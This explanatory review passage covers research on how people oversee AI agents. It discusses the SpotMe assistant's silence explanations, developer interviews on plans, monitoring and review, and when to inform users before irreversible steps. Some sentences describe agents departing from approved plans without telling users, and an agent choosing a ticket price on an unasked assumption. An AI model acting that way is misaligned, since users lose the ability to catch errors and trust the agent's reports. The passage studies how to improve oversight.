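Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, studied an assistant that explains why it stays silent. They first had a researcher play the assistant for 14 people to learn what users expected, then built a working version called SpotMe. It follows the user's screen, speech and mouse while she explores a website of public data. About every 15 seconds, it chooses whether to help, ask if she wants help, or stay silent. A separate panel records these decisions with the evidence and reasons behind them, including selected moments when SpotMe had help to offer but stayed silent.

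In the second study, three of the 16 participants first thought that SpotMe's silences were delays or that it was waiting for a question. After seeing the panel, they described the silences as deliberate. All 16 agreed that seeing these decisions helped them understand how SpotMe worked, but five objected to a decision or to part of its justification. One told SpotMe, "Don't stay silent next time."

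Five participants, including one of the objectors, could see what SpotMe had observed but not how it reached its conclusions about them. One asked how it could tell from mouse movements that she was confused. The panel shows an explanation written for users, not a trace of the model's computation, so it is also uncertain whether the explanation is faithful. The study also had no comparison group, and users' feeling that they understand an assistant is weaker evidence of understanding than correctly predicting what it will do.

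SpotMe helps users with tasks they are doing themselves, but a long-running agent could keep the same kind of record. An entry might read, "I found two ticket prices and used the residents' price without asking, because the school's address is in the state." The teacher would have spotted the error at once. No one has tested whether users would read such a record after a long run, or whether an agent can recognise its own assumptions well enough to write one.

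### Four points at which to inform the user

A designer can inform the user before the agent starts, when it has a plan, while it works or after it finishes. In cars and robots, the timing depends mainly on how quickly the person must react. For long tasks, it also depends on what anyone knows at each point.

| Point | What the user learns | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before the work | Choices the agent can already foresee | Choices that appear only once the work begins |
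| Approval of a plan | The intended steps, while changes are cheap | Details the plan leaves out, and departures from it |
| Watching the run | What the agent is doing now | An important step among many routine ones |
| Review of the result | The finished work, which she can test | Alternatives the agent rejected or never reported |

Asking at the start might not have helped the teacher, because the agent may not have learned that residents pay less until it opened the aquarium's website. It would have been better to ask then.

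For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about the other three points. Many put a lot of effort into the plan, because a design is easier to correct than finished code. One had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make a technical decision in one part and hours later make a different one elsewhere. Several developers then relied on the plan instead of checking the work, assuming the agent had followed it, although a plan only describes what an agent intends to do and the agent can depart from it without telling the user.

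The developers rarely watched their agents closely. They assigned small tasks that finished quickly, and some found it easier to restart an agent that had gone wrong than to redirect it. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% of practitioners sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information. Pu and colleagues cite work by Fernandes and colleagues, who found that verbose reasoning traces can make people perform worse and judge their own performance inaccurately.

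The developers relied most on the final review. They found an agent's code harder to check than their own because they had not thought it through by writing it themselves, and they had to review it again after each correction. So they took shortcuts, such as accepting code that passed its tests or trusting the agent where they knew little themselves. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Longer tasks would leave developers with more to review. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do.

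A review also comes too late for anything the agent cannot undo. The teacher's agent could safely have searched for prices without her, since a wrong search does no harm. The best time to show her both totals was between the search and the payment. A designer could let an agent work freely until the first irreversible step, then have it show the user its assumptions when it asks for permission.

No study has compared all four points on the same task. Yan compared ways of granting permission, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared what people see at the end. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming everything at the end. When people confirm only at the end, one early error can force a restart. A full comparison would give people requests with a hidden conflict, such as a class that includes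 children from another state, and inform each group at a different point. Researchers could then count how many conflicts each group caught, how long it took and how much damage the missed ones did. The runs would also need to be longer. Sidecar's users typically waited about a minute and Yan's users supervised 18 simulated actions, but a user who delegates a day's work may return to thousands of actions.
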